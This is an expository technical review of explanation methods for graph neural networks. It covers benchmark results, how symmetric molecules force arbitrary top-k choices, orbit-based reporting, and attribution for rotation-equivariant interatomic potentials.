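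GNN-LRP (Schnake and colleagues, 2021) applies relevance propagation, the backward method used above on tissue slides, to the walks along which information travels through the layers. Xie, Liu and Shen (2022), in *Explaining Dynamic Graph Neural Networks via Relevance Back-propagation*, write out the propagation rule for a graph convolution, a common type of layer. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the relevance of node j is

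R_j = Σ_b [ V_bj F_j / Σ_a V_ba F_a ] R_b,

where F_j is the state of node j, V_bj is the strength of its link to node b, and R_b is the relevance that b has already received. Xie and colleagues add up the results to score each node. GNN-LRP keeps the separate routes.

The difference matters in a chain a–b–c with states 1, 2 and 3. Let each layer replace a node's state with the sum of its neighbours' states. After one layer the states are 2, 4 and 2, and after two layers the state of b is 2 + 2 = 4. All of this comes from b's own starting value, which passed to a and c and back. Node scores are therefore 0 for a, 4 for b and 0 for c, although deleting a would halve the result. Walk scores show the roles of a and c, since b–a–b and b–c–b get 2 each. However, explanations that use walks are longer. With three neighbours per node and three layers, 27 walks end at every node.

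These methods differ in whether they guarantee relabelling consistency:

| Method | Explanation | Effect of renumbering the nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients with equal baselines | Score for each edge | Scores move with the edges |
| GNNExplainer | Mask optimised for one prediction | A single run can give a different mask |
| PGExplainer | Mask predicted by a trained network | Scores move with the edges only if the order of the endpoints cancels out |
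| SubgraphX | Connected subgraph | Exact Shapley values are consistent; the sampled search may not be |
| GraphSVX | Shapley values of nodes and features | Exact values are consistent; sampled estimates only approximately |
| GNN-LRP | Relevance of each walk | Relevance moves with the walks |

### Planted motifs as an answer key

Early tests used artificial graphs in which researchers had planted the subgraphs that determine the labels. In one of the four node classification datasets of Ying and colleagues, a random network of 300 nodes has 80 five-node "houses" attached to it, plus some random edges. The task is to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside all of them. An explanation scores well if it ranks the edges of the house above the others. GNNExplainer beat gradients and attention weights by 17.1% on average over the four datasets, and by as much as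 43.0% on trees with planted grids. PGExplainer later improved on the best earlier method by up to 24.7% in explaining graph classifications.

Such tests assume that the network uses the whole planted motif. A network might recognise the top of a house from a few of its edges, and an explanation that correctly showed only those edges would score lower for omitting the rest. Similarly, if a graph contains two copies of a motif and the network needs only one, an explanation that identifies one copy is sufficient but includes only half of the expected answer. Xu and colleagues credit *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) with identifying redundant evidence as a pitfall. A later benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) compares each explanation with several equally valid answers and counts the best match.

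Real molecules don't necessarily provide a better standard for judging explanations. Ying and colleagues judged GNNExplainer's results on the Mutagenicity dataset partly by whether it found nitro and amino groups, which chemists associate with mutations. Luong and colleagues excluded this dataset from their tests of explanations because researchers disagree about which explanations are correct. They instead searched millions of real molecules for lactams, a type of ring, and labeled molecules by whether they contain one. No molecule in these datasets has more than one lactam, which removes the most obvious source of redundancy.

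### Keeping and deleting the explanation

Fidelity tests don't require a known correct explanation, and Kosan and colleagues use two of them. Sufficiency is the share of graphs for which the explanation alone leads to the same prediction as the whole graph, and necessity is the share for which deleting the explanation changes the prediction. If a molecule has two nitro groups and the prediction requires only one, either group is sufficient but neither is necessary.

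Sufficiency is also uninformative when a class is defined by an absence. The nitro model outputs 0 for any molecule without a nitro group. It would also output 0 for any part of that molecule, including the empty subgraph, so the smallest sufficient explanation is empty.

Kosan and colleagues compared methods that perturb the graph. No method had the best sufficiency on every dataset. They recommended GNNExplainer or RCExplainer, a method that looks for edges whose removal would change the prediction. Adding edges to an explanation sometimes lowered its sufficiency, because an added edge can be evidence for another class. Small explanations had low necessity.

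Methods that try directly to change the prediction had mixed success. On trees with planted grids, CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for 91% of nodes by deleting 1.4 edges on average, and 93% of the deleted edges belonged to the grids. On AIDS, a dataset of molecules, RCExplainer failed to change the prediction for 91% of graphs when limited to about one deletion per graph.

The researchers also deleted the explanations from all graphs and trained a new network on what was left. The new network was often about as accurate as the original. They conclude that explanations capture only part of the signal in the data. This is not necessarily a fault in the explanations, since the new network can learn from evidence that the original ignored.

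*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) also uses retraining, but uses the explanations to guide it. It scores the explanations by how well the retrained networks handle graphs that differ from the training data. This favors explanations that identify a stable rule, which may not be the rule the original network followed.

Some networks produce an explanation as part of the prediction. RAGE, proposed by Luong and colleagues, gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1 and then classifies the weighted graph. They argue that this guarantees that the prediction uses nothing outside the explanation. That holds for the full set of weights, but a reader who sees only the heaviest edges may miss messages that pass along the lighter ones. The part that sets the weights also takes the whole graph as input, so the weights can carry information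 about the rest of it. RAGE was about as accurate as ordinary networks, with an area under the ROC curve of 87.7% on Mutagenicity compared with 88.0% for a standard graph convolutional network. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) examined several self-explaining networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

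### Agreement between runs

To test stability, Kosan and colleagues ran each method three times on the same trained network with different random seeds. They kept the ten highest-scoring edges each time and computed the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two explanations share divided by the number that appear in either. They describe GNNExplainer's result as around 0.5, which means that two explanations of ten edges have six or seven in common. The figure varies widely between datasets. The table gives averages over the three pairs of runs, along with the similarity one would expect from picking ten edges at random in a graph of average size:

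| Dataset | Edges per graph | Random choice | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

GNNExplainer's stability falls steadily as the graphs grow. Much of its high score on the AIDS dataset is due to chance, because ten edges make up most of a molecule. On IMDB-B, a collection of actor networks, two GNNExplainer runs share only about three edges out of ten. RCExplainer's stability stays above 0.7 throughout.

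GNNExplainer's explanations changed from run to run, but their sufficiency hardly did. Kosan and colleagues infer that many explanations of similar quality exist and that a single one is incomplete. In a test by Xu and colleagues, swaps between interchangeable substructures explained only 0.4% of the differing pairs. A method can also easily be stable without being right, since one that always returned the first ten edges in storage would score 1 for stability.

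Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of a graph convolutional network with those of three other types of network trained on the same data, and found mostly low similarity. The explanations may differ and still be correct, because different networks can rely on different evidence.

### The 2026 benchmarks

Ying and colleagues argued in 2019 that gradients were unsuitable for graphs because an edge is either present or absent, while a gradient describes a tiny change. In the largest recent comparison, gradient methods came first. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested eight methods on classification and regression tasks for nodes and edges, generating about two million explanations. Their main measure, pertinence, deletes edges in order of their scores and counts the share of steps at which the output is lower than after the same number of random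 deletions. A random ranking should get about 0.5. For features, the test substitutes values from another part of the data instead of deleting. The averages for node classification were:

| Method | Pertinence of edge scores | Pertinence of feature scores | Edges deleted before the class changed, up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 0.94 | 37.0 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 0.94 | 38.4 |
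| Guided Backpropagation | 0.84 | 0.61 | 39.6 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 0.58 | 39.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.75 | 0.87 | 43.1 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.61 | 42.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.90 | 42.8 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.52 | 61.4 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution are variants that suppress negative signals during the backward pass. GraphMask learns which messages can be erased. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient for most tasks, because Integrated Gradients is only marginally better and takes about 100 times as long. The measure counts ties as failures, so values below 0.5 do not prove that a ranking is worse than random.

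The gap between Input×Gradient and saliency probably comes from how they treat the gradient's sign. An edge that is present has weight 1, so multiplying by the input leaves its gradient unchanged, whereas saliency maps usually take the absolute value. Saliency maps can therefore give a high rank to an edge that counts against the prediction, and deleting that edge raises the output.

GNNExplainer was designed to find important edges, but its edge scores were close to random on all four types of task, with pertinence between 0.48 and 0.60. Nerini and colleagues attribute this to the method relying on random perturbations and lacking access to the model's internals. That can't be the whole explanation, because GNNExplainer also uses gradients, which pass through the model to the mask. A likelier reason is that it looks for edges that are enough to preserve the prediction, while the test measures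 the damage from deleting them. When a node has many redundant neighbours, the edges to a few of them can be enough, even though deleting those edges does little.

The benchmark does not show which method is best for molecules, because it has no whole-graph classification tasks. It also excludes PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, which did not meet its requirements on licences, tasks and types of output. Research on whole graphs still uses fidelity. For example, *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) evaluates a new method, SeeExplainer, by fidelity on ten datasets, including Mutagenicity and several protein datasets.

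*GnnXemplar* (2025) reports that explainers built for classifying small graphs do not work well for nodes in large graphs, even when they receive only the neighbourhood that the network can use. This neighbourhood may also be too big to read as a drawing, so the method describes the network's behaviour in written rules. In a survey of 60 people, participants preferred textual explanations to pictures of subgraphs.

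## Molecules with two identical groups, where a short explanation must pick one

In 1,4-dinitrobenzene, two nitro groups are attached to opposite ends of a ring of six carbon atoms. Without its hydrogens, the molecule is a graph of 12 atoms and 12 bonds. Turning it end over end swaps the nitro groups and leaves the graph unchanged, so the swap is an automorphism. Any explanation method that satisfies relabelling consistency must therefore give the two groups equal scores, by the proof in the opening section.

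Xu and colleagues trace this equality through the layers of a graph network. Two atoms that trade places in the swap start with the same features and receive matching messages in every layer, so they have equal states after the last one. For the same reason, keeping only the left nitro group gives the same output as keeping only the right one. Gradients, deletion tests and Shapley values are all computed from such outputs, so they also give the two groups equal scores.

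However, a chemist rarely sees all the scores, because most reports show only the k highest-scoring bonds. If only some of a set of tied bonds fit in the top k, the sorting program has to break the tie, and common programs do so by the bonds' order in the array. Suppose the four N–O bonds share the highest score and k is 2. The report may then contain both N–O bonds of one nitro group and neither of the other's, although the model treats the two groups identically.

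### Why no selection rule escapes

Suppose a model predicts that a molecule causes mutations if at least one nitrogen has bonds to two oxygens. Call a set of bonds valid if keeping only those bonds preserves the prediction, and minimal if no smaller part of it is also valid. Dinitrobenzene has two minimal valid sets, the N–O bonds on the left and those on the right. For this molecule, no rule can meet all three requirements a user might have: returning a single set, always returning a minimal one, and satisfying relabelling consistency.

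The reason is the same as for tied scores. An automorphism gives back the same graph, so a rule that is consistent under relabelling must return a set that the automorphism maps to itself. But the swap exchanges the left and right pairs, so the rule cannot return either pair alone.

Xu and colleagues prove more generally that a rule with all three properties exists for a graph exactly when at least one minimal valid explanation is unchanged by every automorphism. This condition is necessary by the argument above, and it is sufficient because the rule can return that explanation.

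The conflict therefore depends on the model and the definition of validity as well as the molecule. If the model required two nitro groups, the only minimal explanation would be all four N–O bonds, a set that every automorphism maps to itself. With the original model, the conflict remains under a deletion test. The smallest deletion that changes the prediction removes one N–O bond from each group. There are four such deletions, and swapping the two oxygens of one group turns one deletion into another.

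A method can avoid the conflict by giving up minimality and reporting both groups. The larger set is still valid only if extra bonds never spoil an explanation, and Kosan and colleagues found in their benchmark that they sometimes do. A method can also give up the single answer by listing the two pairs as alternatives. An ordinary top-k report gives up relabelling consistency instead, usually with no notice to the reader.

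### Curie's principle

The underlying mathematics is much older than graph networks. In 1894 the physicist Pierre Curie, who was studying crystals, concluded that the symmetries of causes must reappear in their effects, although effects can be more symmetric than their causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) groups this with older arguments such as Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bundles of hay because it has no reason to choose either. Philosophers still argue about the principle's status in physics, and one objection is that it is a truism, since whether it succeeds depends on what one labels as the cause. This objection has little force for a neural network, because the input and output are fixed and the principle becomes a theorem.

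Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, proved that an equivariant network's output must be at least as symmetric as its input, and showed this in an experiment. They trained one network to deform a rectangle into a square, which worked, and another to deform a square into a rectangle, which failed however long they trained it. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged but turns a wide rectangle into a tall one, so the second network's output gave equal weight to both rectangles.

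Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2023), in *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks*, state the theorem in the form that the trilemma uses: every symmetry of the input is also a symmetry of an equivariant function's output. They also prove that symmetric inputs have measure zero among lists of real numbers, so, for example, a list of randomly drawn real numbers almost never contains two equal entries. They warn that this result does not apply to discrete inputs such as graphs, and that real data may favour symmetric inputs anyway. Xu and colleagues credit them with this form of the theorem but misread them as dismissing symmetric inputs as having measure zero. Xu and colleagues add a test for when the theorem affects a top-k report, and measure how often it does.

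### When a budget must split an orbit

For a network that uses atom types but not bond types, dinitrobenzene has four orbits, or groups of interchangeable bonds. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Bonds | Size of the orbit | Score of each bond |
|---|---|---|
| N–O | 4 | 0.9 |
| C–N | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ring bonds next to a C–N bond | 4 | 0.3 |
| Other ring bonds | 2 | 0.1 |

A report maps to itself under every automorphism exactly when it consists of whole orbits. If a report maps to itself under every automorphism and contains a bond e, it must contain every other bond in e's orbit, because each of those bonds is the image of e under some automorphism. Conversely, automorphisms move bonds only within their orbits, so a report made of whole orbits always maps to itself. Xu and colleagues also verified this step in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

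Let t be the k-th highest score and a the number of bonds that score above t. A report with a fixed budget of k bonds must contain those a bonds and fill the remaining k − a places with bonds that score exactly t. It can avoid splitting an orbit if and only if k − a is the combined size of one or more of the orbits with score t.

With k = 5, t is 0.5 and a is 4. One place remains for the two bonds in the C–N orbit, so the report must split the orbit. With k = 6, both C–N bonds fit. With k = 8, two places remain for an orbit of four, so the report must split that orbit. Among budgets up to 12, only 4, 6, 10 and 12 avoid splitting an orbit. All four orbits have an even size, so an odd budget splits one whatever the scores are.

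The words "combined size of some of the orbits" matter when different orbits have the same score. Suppose the ring bonds next to a C–N bond also score 0.5. With k = 6, a report could take both C–N bonds and split no orbit, but a program that follows array order might take one C–N bond and one ring bond, splitting both orbits. Such ties occurred in 25 MUTAG molecules, but none of the 165 splits that Xu and colleagues found on this dataset could have been avoided by choosing differently among tied orbits.

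To test the criterion, they applied the automorphisms to each top-k report and ran the trained network on the original and transformed subgraphs. The criterion agreed with the network's outputs in all 21,298 decisions, across several datasets and three types of network. (A few decisions disagreed in the last digit when the rounding tolerance was absolute instead of relative.) They acknowledge that this is a consistency check. Exact equivariance guarantees the agreement, so the result mainly shows that the software contains no hidden source of asymmetry.

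### How common the problem is

| Dataset | Graphs examined | Graphs with a nontrivial automorphism | Budgets from 1 to 20 that must split an orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | 93.4% | not reported |
| MUTAG | 188 | 100.0% | 39.8% |
| PROTEINS | 250 | 88.4% | 19.5% |
| BBBP | 250 | 70.0% | 22.3% |

The last column covers only symmetric graphs. Symmetry is clearly common in molecular data, but a chemist would care about it less often than the third column suggests, because a molecule counts as symmetric even if only two identical atoms can be swapped. Every MUTAG molecule qualifies because it has a nitro group with two interchangeable oxygens, and in any dataset that lists hydrogens, a single methyl group is enough.

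Artificial benchmarks have less symmetry, partly by accident. The "houses" that Ying and colleagues added to random networks are mirror-symmetric, but their program breaks this symmetry by connecting each house to the network at a corner that the reflection moves. Attaching the house at the tip of its roof restores the symmetry. Xu and colleagues found no symmetric instances among the original houses. For predictions about a single node, they count only automorphisms that fix that node and act within the part of the graph that can influence it. Without the second restriction, the counts would be meaningless, because the tree in one benchmark has more than 10⁵⁰ automorphisms, nearly all of them in branches that no explanation can include.

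The closest case to dinitrobenzene is a set of 25 MUTAG molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups. The table shows how many of the 25 reports contained exactly one of the two groups.

| Method | Average ratio between the groups' scores | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| GNNExplainer | 1.67 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

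Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used a budget of 10 for molecules. At that budget, Integrated Gradients scored the two groups equally, but 24.0% of the reports showed only one. In each of those cases, the network's output was the same for the mirror-image report. At small budgets, most reports contained neither group.

The 24.0% rate comes from only six of 25 molecules, so its 95% interval is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%. For saliency, with three molecules, the same formula gives about 4% to 30%. The table therefore cannot show that one gradient method is safer than the other. With two more types of network included, the rate for gradient methods ranged from 4.8% to 36.7%.

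GNNExplainer also reaches 24.0%, but for a different reason: its optimised edge weights can differ even when the two groups are equivalent. In the most extreme molecule, it gave one nitro group 3.515 and the other 1.198, although the network's outputs for the two corresponding subgraphs were identical to the last bit. A chemist would conclude from these scores that one group matters almost three times as much as the other. This is arguably worse than an arbitrary choice between equal scores, because a reader who checked the full list of scores would see a tie but not this error.

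### Ties created by what the model does not read

A structural formula usually shows a nitro group with one double and one single N–O bond. The graph convolutional network (GCN) in these experiments receives the atom types and connections but not the bond types, so swapping the two oxygens leaves its output unchanged. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on all 188 MUTAG molecules. The graph of dinitrobenzene has 16 automorphisms without bond types, but only four if the data mark the N–O bonds as single and double and all ring bonds as aromatic.

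On average, 16.2% of the bonds in a MUTAG molecule lie in an orbit that bond types would split, and in one molecule 90.9% do. Any method that satisfies relabelling consistency must give the bonds in such an orbit equal scores, even if a chemist considers them different.

The two oxygens of a nitro group are chemically equivalent, because the electrons of the double bond spread evenly over both N–O bonds. They differ only in the drawing, so the paper is wrong to describe them as chemically different atoms that the network cannot distinguish. The network treats them the same, which is more accurate than the annotation. A carboxylic acid stored without hydrogens is a clearer example of lost information, because its two oxygens do differ but a network that ignores bond types cannot distinguish them.

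Xu and colleagues tested whether the missing input causes the ties or whether another architecture would resolve them without it. They compared the GCN with GINE, a graph network that uses bond types, and with a control version of GINE in which every bond has the same type. The table gives the share of atom pairs in MUTAG for which each network computes different states.

| Atom pairs | GCN | GINE, all bonds alike | GINE with bond types |
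|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable even with bond types (371) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Interchangeable only without bond types (360) | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |

The control differs from the full GINE only in the information it receives, so that information accounts for the difference in their results. But even with this information, GINE separated only 13.9% of the pairs that bond types distinguish on Mutagenicity. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which 82.8% of bonds have the same type, and conclude that a network uses an annotation only if it helps with the task. Poor training could also explain part of the result, since they trained the network only once and its training accuracy was 0.831, compared with 0.968 on MUTAG.

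Networks can also ignore differences that no symmetry accounts for. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) finds graphs whose internal node activations match those of a reference graph, even though their structure and node features clearly differ. However, two atoms with equal states may still receive different attribution scores if they are not interchangeable.

Two nodes can have the same new state but different gradients, as a five-node example shows. Node b has neighbours u and c, and node c has neighbours b, w and w′. Every node starts with the value 1, a single layer replaces it with the square of the sum of its neighbours' values, and the output is the sum of the new states. Both u and w have one neighbour, so their new states are both 1. But u affects the output through b, whose neighbours' values sum to 2, while w affects it through c, whose neighbours'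 values sum to 3. The gradients of the output with respect to the starting values are therefore 2 × 2 = 4 for u and 2 × 3 = 6 for w. Node w′ is interchangeable with w, so its gradient is also 6.

In MUTAG, the GCN computes equal states for 325 pairs of atoms that no automorphism connects. Saliency gave equal scores to 57.9% of these pairs, and Integrated Gradients to 20.0%. Both methods gave equal scores to all 731 pairs that an automorphism does connect. A proof that a graph network can't distinguish two nodes therefore doesn't guarantee that their attributions are equal.

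### Reporting whole orbits

Xu and colleagues propose a change to the last step of the explanation, which works with any scoring method and needs no retraining:

1. Compute the automorphisms of the graph with standard software, treating two atoms as alike only if all their features match. For a prediction about one node, keep only the automorphisms that leave this node in place.
2. Group the bonds into orbits.
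3. Rank the orbits by the average score of their bonds.
4. Add whole orbits to the report, from the top, until it contains at least k bonds.
5. Return the report together with the number of orbits and the size of the largest one.

With the dinitrobenzene scores in the table, a budget of 5 returns six bonds: the four N–O bonds and the two C–N bonds. Step 3 also removes the differences between GNNExplainer's scores for interchangeable bonds, because it replaces those scores with their average.

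On MUTAG, the share of reports that split an orbit fell from 83.8% to zero, and reports grew by 0.43 bonds on average. Deleting the reported bonds lowered the predicted class's score by 5.1425, compared with 5.1312 before, a small difference that the extra bonds can explain. Finding the automorphisms took a median of 0.11 milliseconds per molecule and at most 0.89 milliseconds.

The average doesn't show what would happen to highly symmetric molecules. The 90 bonds of the football-shaped carbon molecule C₆₀ form only two orbits, of 60 and 30 bonds, so with a budget of 10 bonds, the method would return at least 30. The method also returns the same four N–O bonds whether one nitro group is enough for the prediction or the model requires both, a distinction the chemist may need. Listing the groups as alternatives would preserve this distinction, but fidelity measures and comparisons with known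 answers mostly take a single subgraph.

### Stable but arbitrary

Xu and colleagues applied the stability test of Kosan and colleagues, which measures how much reports overlap between runs, to one set of tied scores with three ways of handling the tie. Choosing by array order and reporting the whole orbit both scored 1.0000, while drawing a random member of the tied set scored 0.8005. Array order got a perfect score even though its choice is arbitrary, because it makes the same choice in every run.

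Shuffling the stored edge list before each run would show the difference. Xu and colleagues did this for a method with tied scores. Up to 10.6% of the reports on symmetric graphs changed, depending on the setting, and none of the reports on asymmetric graphs did.

The choice may also change from one run to the next. The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.topk*, a widely used function for selecting the largest values, warns that the indices of tied elements may vary between calls. NVIDIA's *Top-K* documentation describes determinism as the intended default, but the version it covers supports only a mode that doesn't guarantee it. Users must request this mode explicitly, and it may return any valid subset of the elements tied at the cut. Explanation software also varies in how it treats ties. The original GNNExplainer code keeps every edge above a threshold, which preserves both nitro groups,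 while the version in the PyTorch Geometric library keeps the top k edges and can lose one of the groups.

### Whether one representative is enough

One could argue that this matters little, because highlighting one nitro group and noting that an identical one exists gives a chemist the whole explanation in its shortest form.

Kaba and Ravanbakhsh define this idea precisely and call it relaxed equivariance. If the input changes by a symmetry g, the output must change by g combined with some automorphism of the input. An explanation may then choose the left nitro group in one numbering and the right one in another. They argue that equivariance is too strict whenever a task calls for one of several equally good answers, as when a program must return a single shortest path.

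Choosing by array order can fail even this weaker condition. With k = 2, one numbering of dinitrobenzene may put both N–O bonds of the same nitro group first, and another may put one bond from each group first. No automorphism turns the first report into the second, and only the first preserves the prediction of a model that detects one nitro group. Xu and colleagues found that a randomly drawn report was a mirror image of the one chosen by array order in 93.1% of cases. In the other 6.9%, the choice may have affected more than the label.

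Numbering the atoms by a fixed canonical procedure would solve this part of the problem, because two runs could then differ only by an automorphism, but the explanation could still pick either of the two identical groups. *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance* (2023) shows that no canonical numbering can be equivariant for an input that has symmetries of its own. *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* makes the probabilities equivariant instead of the individual answer. An explainer that did this would show each nitro group half the time, which is fair on average but gives a single reader no more information than array order does.

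Showing one representative is enough for a reader who wants to know what was sufficient for the prediction, provided that it is a whole functional group and is shown with a note that the other group would do equally well. It is less useful to a chemist who plans to change the molecule. Removing the highlighted group from dinitrobenzene does not change the one-group model's prediction, because the other group is still there. Software that counts how often each atom appears in explanations, or compares explanations with a list of known toxic groups, will usually ignore the note. Writing the note also requires finding the orbits first, so showing a single representative saves space but no computation.

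## Explaining networks that respect rotation in three dimensions

The graph networks in the last two sections take a molecule's bonds as input, but not its shape. A machine-learned interatomic potential needs the shape because it predicts the energy of a group of atoms from their elements and positions. Chemists use such models in simulations as a fast substitute for quantum calculations. The predicted energy must stay the same when we rotate the molecule, move it or renumber its atoms.

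### Scalars and vectors inside the network

A network can respect rotation by using only distances and angles. *RISE* (2025), which presents an explanation method for 3D molecular graphs, calls such networks invariant. Equivariant networks also carry features that rotate with the molecule. A lecture from Geometric Deep Learning shows why these features are useful with the example of glucose, whose ring can take the shape of a chair or a boat. A network that passes only scalars between neighbouring atoms cannot distinguish the two shapes. To do so, it also needs the relative orientation of the molecule's parts.

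Suppose each neighbour sends the central atom an arrow of length 1 pointing towards that neighbour, and the central atom's vector feature is the sum of these arrows. In carbon dioxide, the two oxygens lie on opposite sides of the carbon, so the arrows cancel. In water, the bonds meet at about 104.5 degrees, so the squared length of the sum is 2 + 2 cos 104.5° ≈ 1.5. Counting neighbours would give 2 for both molecules. The sum rotates with the molecule, but its squared length stays the same, so the network can use the squared length to compute an energy.

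*TrimSO(2)* (2026) describes the general scheme, in which each feature has a degree ℓ. Degree 0 is a scalar, degree 1 is a vector, and higher degrees describe more complicated angular patterns. A feature of degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 components, and a rotation multiplies them by an orthogonal matrix D^(ℓ). For scalars this matrix is the number 1.

Most standard neural network operations would break this rule. For example, setting negative components to zero turns (3, −4, 0) into (3, 0, 0), which has length 3. If the original vector is first rotated by a quarter turn, it becomes (4, 3, 0), which the operation leaves unchanged, with length 5. Equivariant networks therefore use other operations. *Ab Initio Accuracy Beyond the Cutoff* (2026) lists tensor products, contractions to scalars, and gating, which multiplies a whole vector by a scalar. A tensor product combines two features using fixed numbers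 called Clebsch–Gordan coefficients. Two vectors have nine products of components, which regroup into a dot product (one number), a cross product (three) and a feature of degree 2 (five). According to *EquiformerV3* (2026), many networks use tensor products to combine a neighbour's features with the direction to that neighbour.

### Scores that survive a rotation

Rotating a molecule mixes the x, y and z coordinates of every atom, whereas reordering a set only moves each score to a new place. In the earlier example of the squared distance from the origin, Integrated Gradients gave the coordinates of the point (3, 4) scores of 9 and 16. If the axes are rotated so that the same point lies at (5, 0), the scores become 25 and 0. The total is 25 in both cases, but the individual scores depend on the choice of axes as well as on the point.

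Adding up the coordinates does not always remove the effect of rotation. In that example, the entries of the plain gradient add up to 14 before a quarter turn and to −2 after it.

To find scores that do survive, let rᵢ be the position of atom i and gᵢ the gradient of the model's output f with respect to that position. For an invariant model, a rotation R turns gᵢ into Rgᵢ, by the derivation given earlier. Rotations preserve lengths and dot products, so

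‖Rgᵢ‖ = ‖gᵢ‖ and (Rrᵢ) · (Rgᵢ) = rᵢ · gᵢ.

The length of the gradient is therefore a valid score for an atom, although it has no sign. The product rᵢ · gᵢ gives a signed score, which is Input×Gradient summed over the atom's three coordinates.

Moving the molecule causes a new problem for the product. Translation invariance means that f(r₁ + t, …, rₙ + t) = f(r₁, …, rₙ) for every shift t. Differentiating with respect to t gives

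Σ gᵢ = 0.

Shifting every atom by t changes the positions but not the gradients, so the score of atom i becomes rᵢ · gᵢ + t · gᵢ. The total changes by t · Σ gᵢ, which is zero. The choice of origin therefore affects individual atoms' scores but not their total.

Suppose a spring joins two atoms, A and B, and its energy is ½(d − 1)², where d is the distance between them. At d = 2 the energy is 0.5, and its gradient along the direction from A to B is −1 for A's position and +1 for B's.

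| Origin | Score of A | Score of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Midway between A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten units before A | −10 | 12 | 2 |

The Input×Gradient total is the rate at which the energy changes as the whole molecule expands, not the energy itself. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) classifies Input×Gradient as a method with an implicit baseline. Here that baseline is the origin, which has no physical meaning.

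Centring the molecule first removes the dependence on the origin, but then unrelated atoms can affect each other's scores. With the origin midway between them, A and B each score 1. Adding a third atom eight units beyond B that interacts with neither moves the average position to two units beyond B. The scores become 4 for A, −2 for B and 0 for the third atom.

Scores for pairs avoid this. The vector from atom i to atom j does not change when the molecule is translated, and its dot product with the derivative of the output with respect to that vector is invariant under both rotation and translation. In the example, the pair A–B gets 2 wherever the origin is. However, pair scores are not always unique in molecules with more than four atoms. Five atoms have ten distances between them, but nine numbers fix their shape, so one distance cannot change while the other nine stay the same. Two formulas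 can therefore agree on every possible arrangement of the atoms and still have different derivatives with respect to a distance, so two networks that make identical predictions may give the same pair different scores.

### Forces are not importance scores

In an interatomic potential, the force on an atom is minus the gradient of the energy. *Machine learning interatomic potentials and orientational defects in polymers* (2026) explains that potentials such as MACE, a widely used equivariant network, compute forces this way. Because the gradients sum to zero, as derived above, the atoms exert no net force on the molecule as a whole.

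This makes the gradient a poor guide to what holds a molecule together. Separating the two atoms of a hydrogen molecule takes about 4.5 electronvolts (eV), but at their resting distance the force on each is zero, so the gradient length and the product rᵢ · gᵢ are zero too. Squeezing the molecule slightly produces large forces, even though the bond is no more important than before. Ranking atoms by force finds those under strain, which may be what someone debugging a simulation wants, but it can't distinguish between atoms in a fully relaxed molecule because the force on every atom is zero.

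Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients at arrangements of the atoms other than the present one, but as with point clouds, a baseline that respects rotation has to put all the atoms at one point. The real energy of that arrangement would be infinite, and the model has no training data for it.

### Energies of fragments

Removal methods compare the energy of a molecule with the energies of its fragments. Chemists have long done something similar with the many-body expansion. The two-body term for a pair of atoms is the energy of the pair minus the energies of the separate atoms. The three-body term is the energy of the triple minus its two-body terms and the energies of its separate atoms, and so on for larger groups. The single-atom energies and all the higher terms add up to the total energy. Dividing each term equally among its atoms gives each atom its Shapley value.

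In *Resolving the Body-Order Paradox of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Chong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained models get these terms right. They trained three networks on clusters of eight hydrogen atoms: MACE, the invariant network SOAP-BPNN, and PET, a transformer that does not enforce exact rotational symmetry. The energy errors were below 0.025 eV per atom on intact clusters but averaged 0.325 eV per atom on fragments of the same clusters.

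Each network had a different expansion, and none matched the quantum calculations. In MACE, the important terms involved at most four atoms. In PET, the terms kept alternating in sign and did not shrink toward zero. In SOAP-BPNN, the pattern depended on how densely the atoms were packed. Chong and colleagues explain that a network trained on reasonably stable structures has to extrapolate when it receives distorted fragments, and that its training does not determine the answer. Shapley values computed from such energies would be correct for the network but would provide little information about hydrogen.

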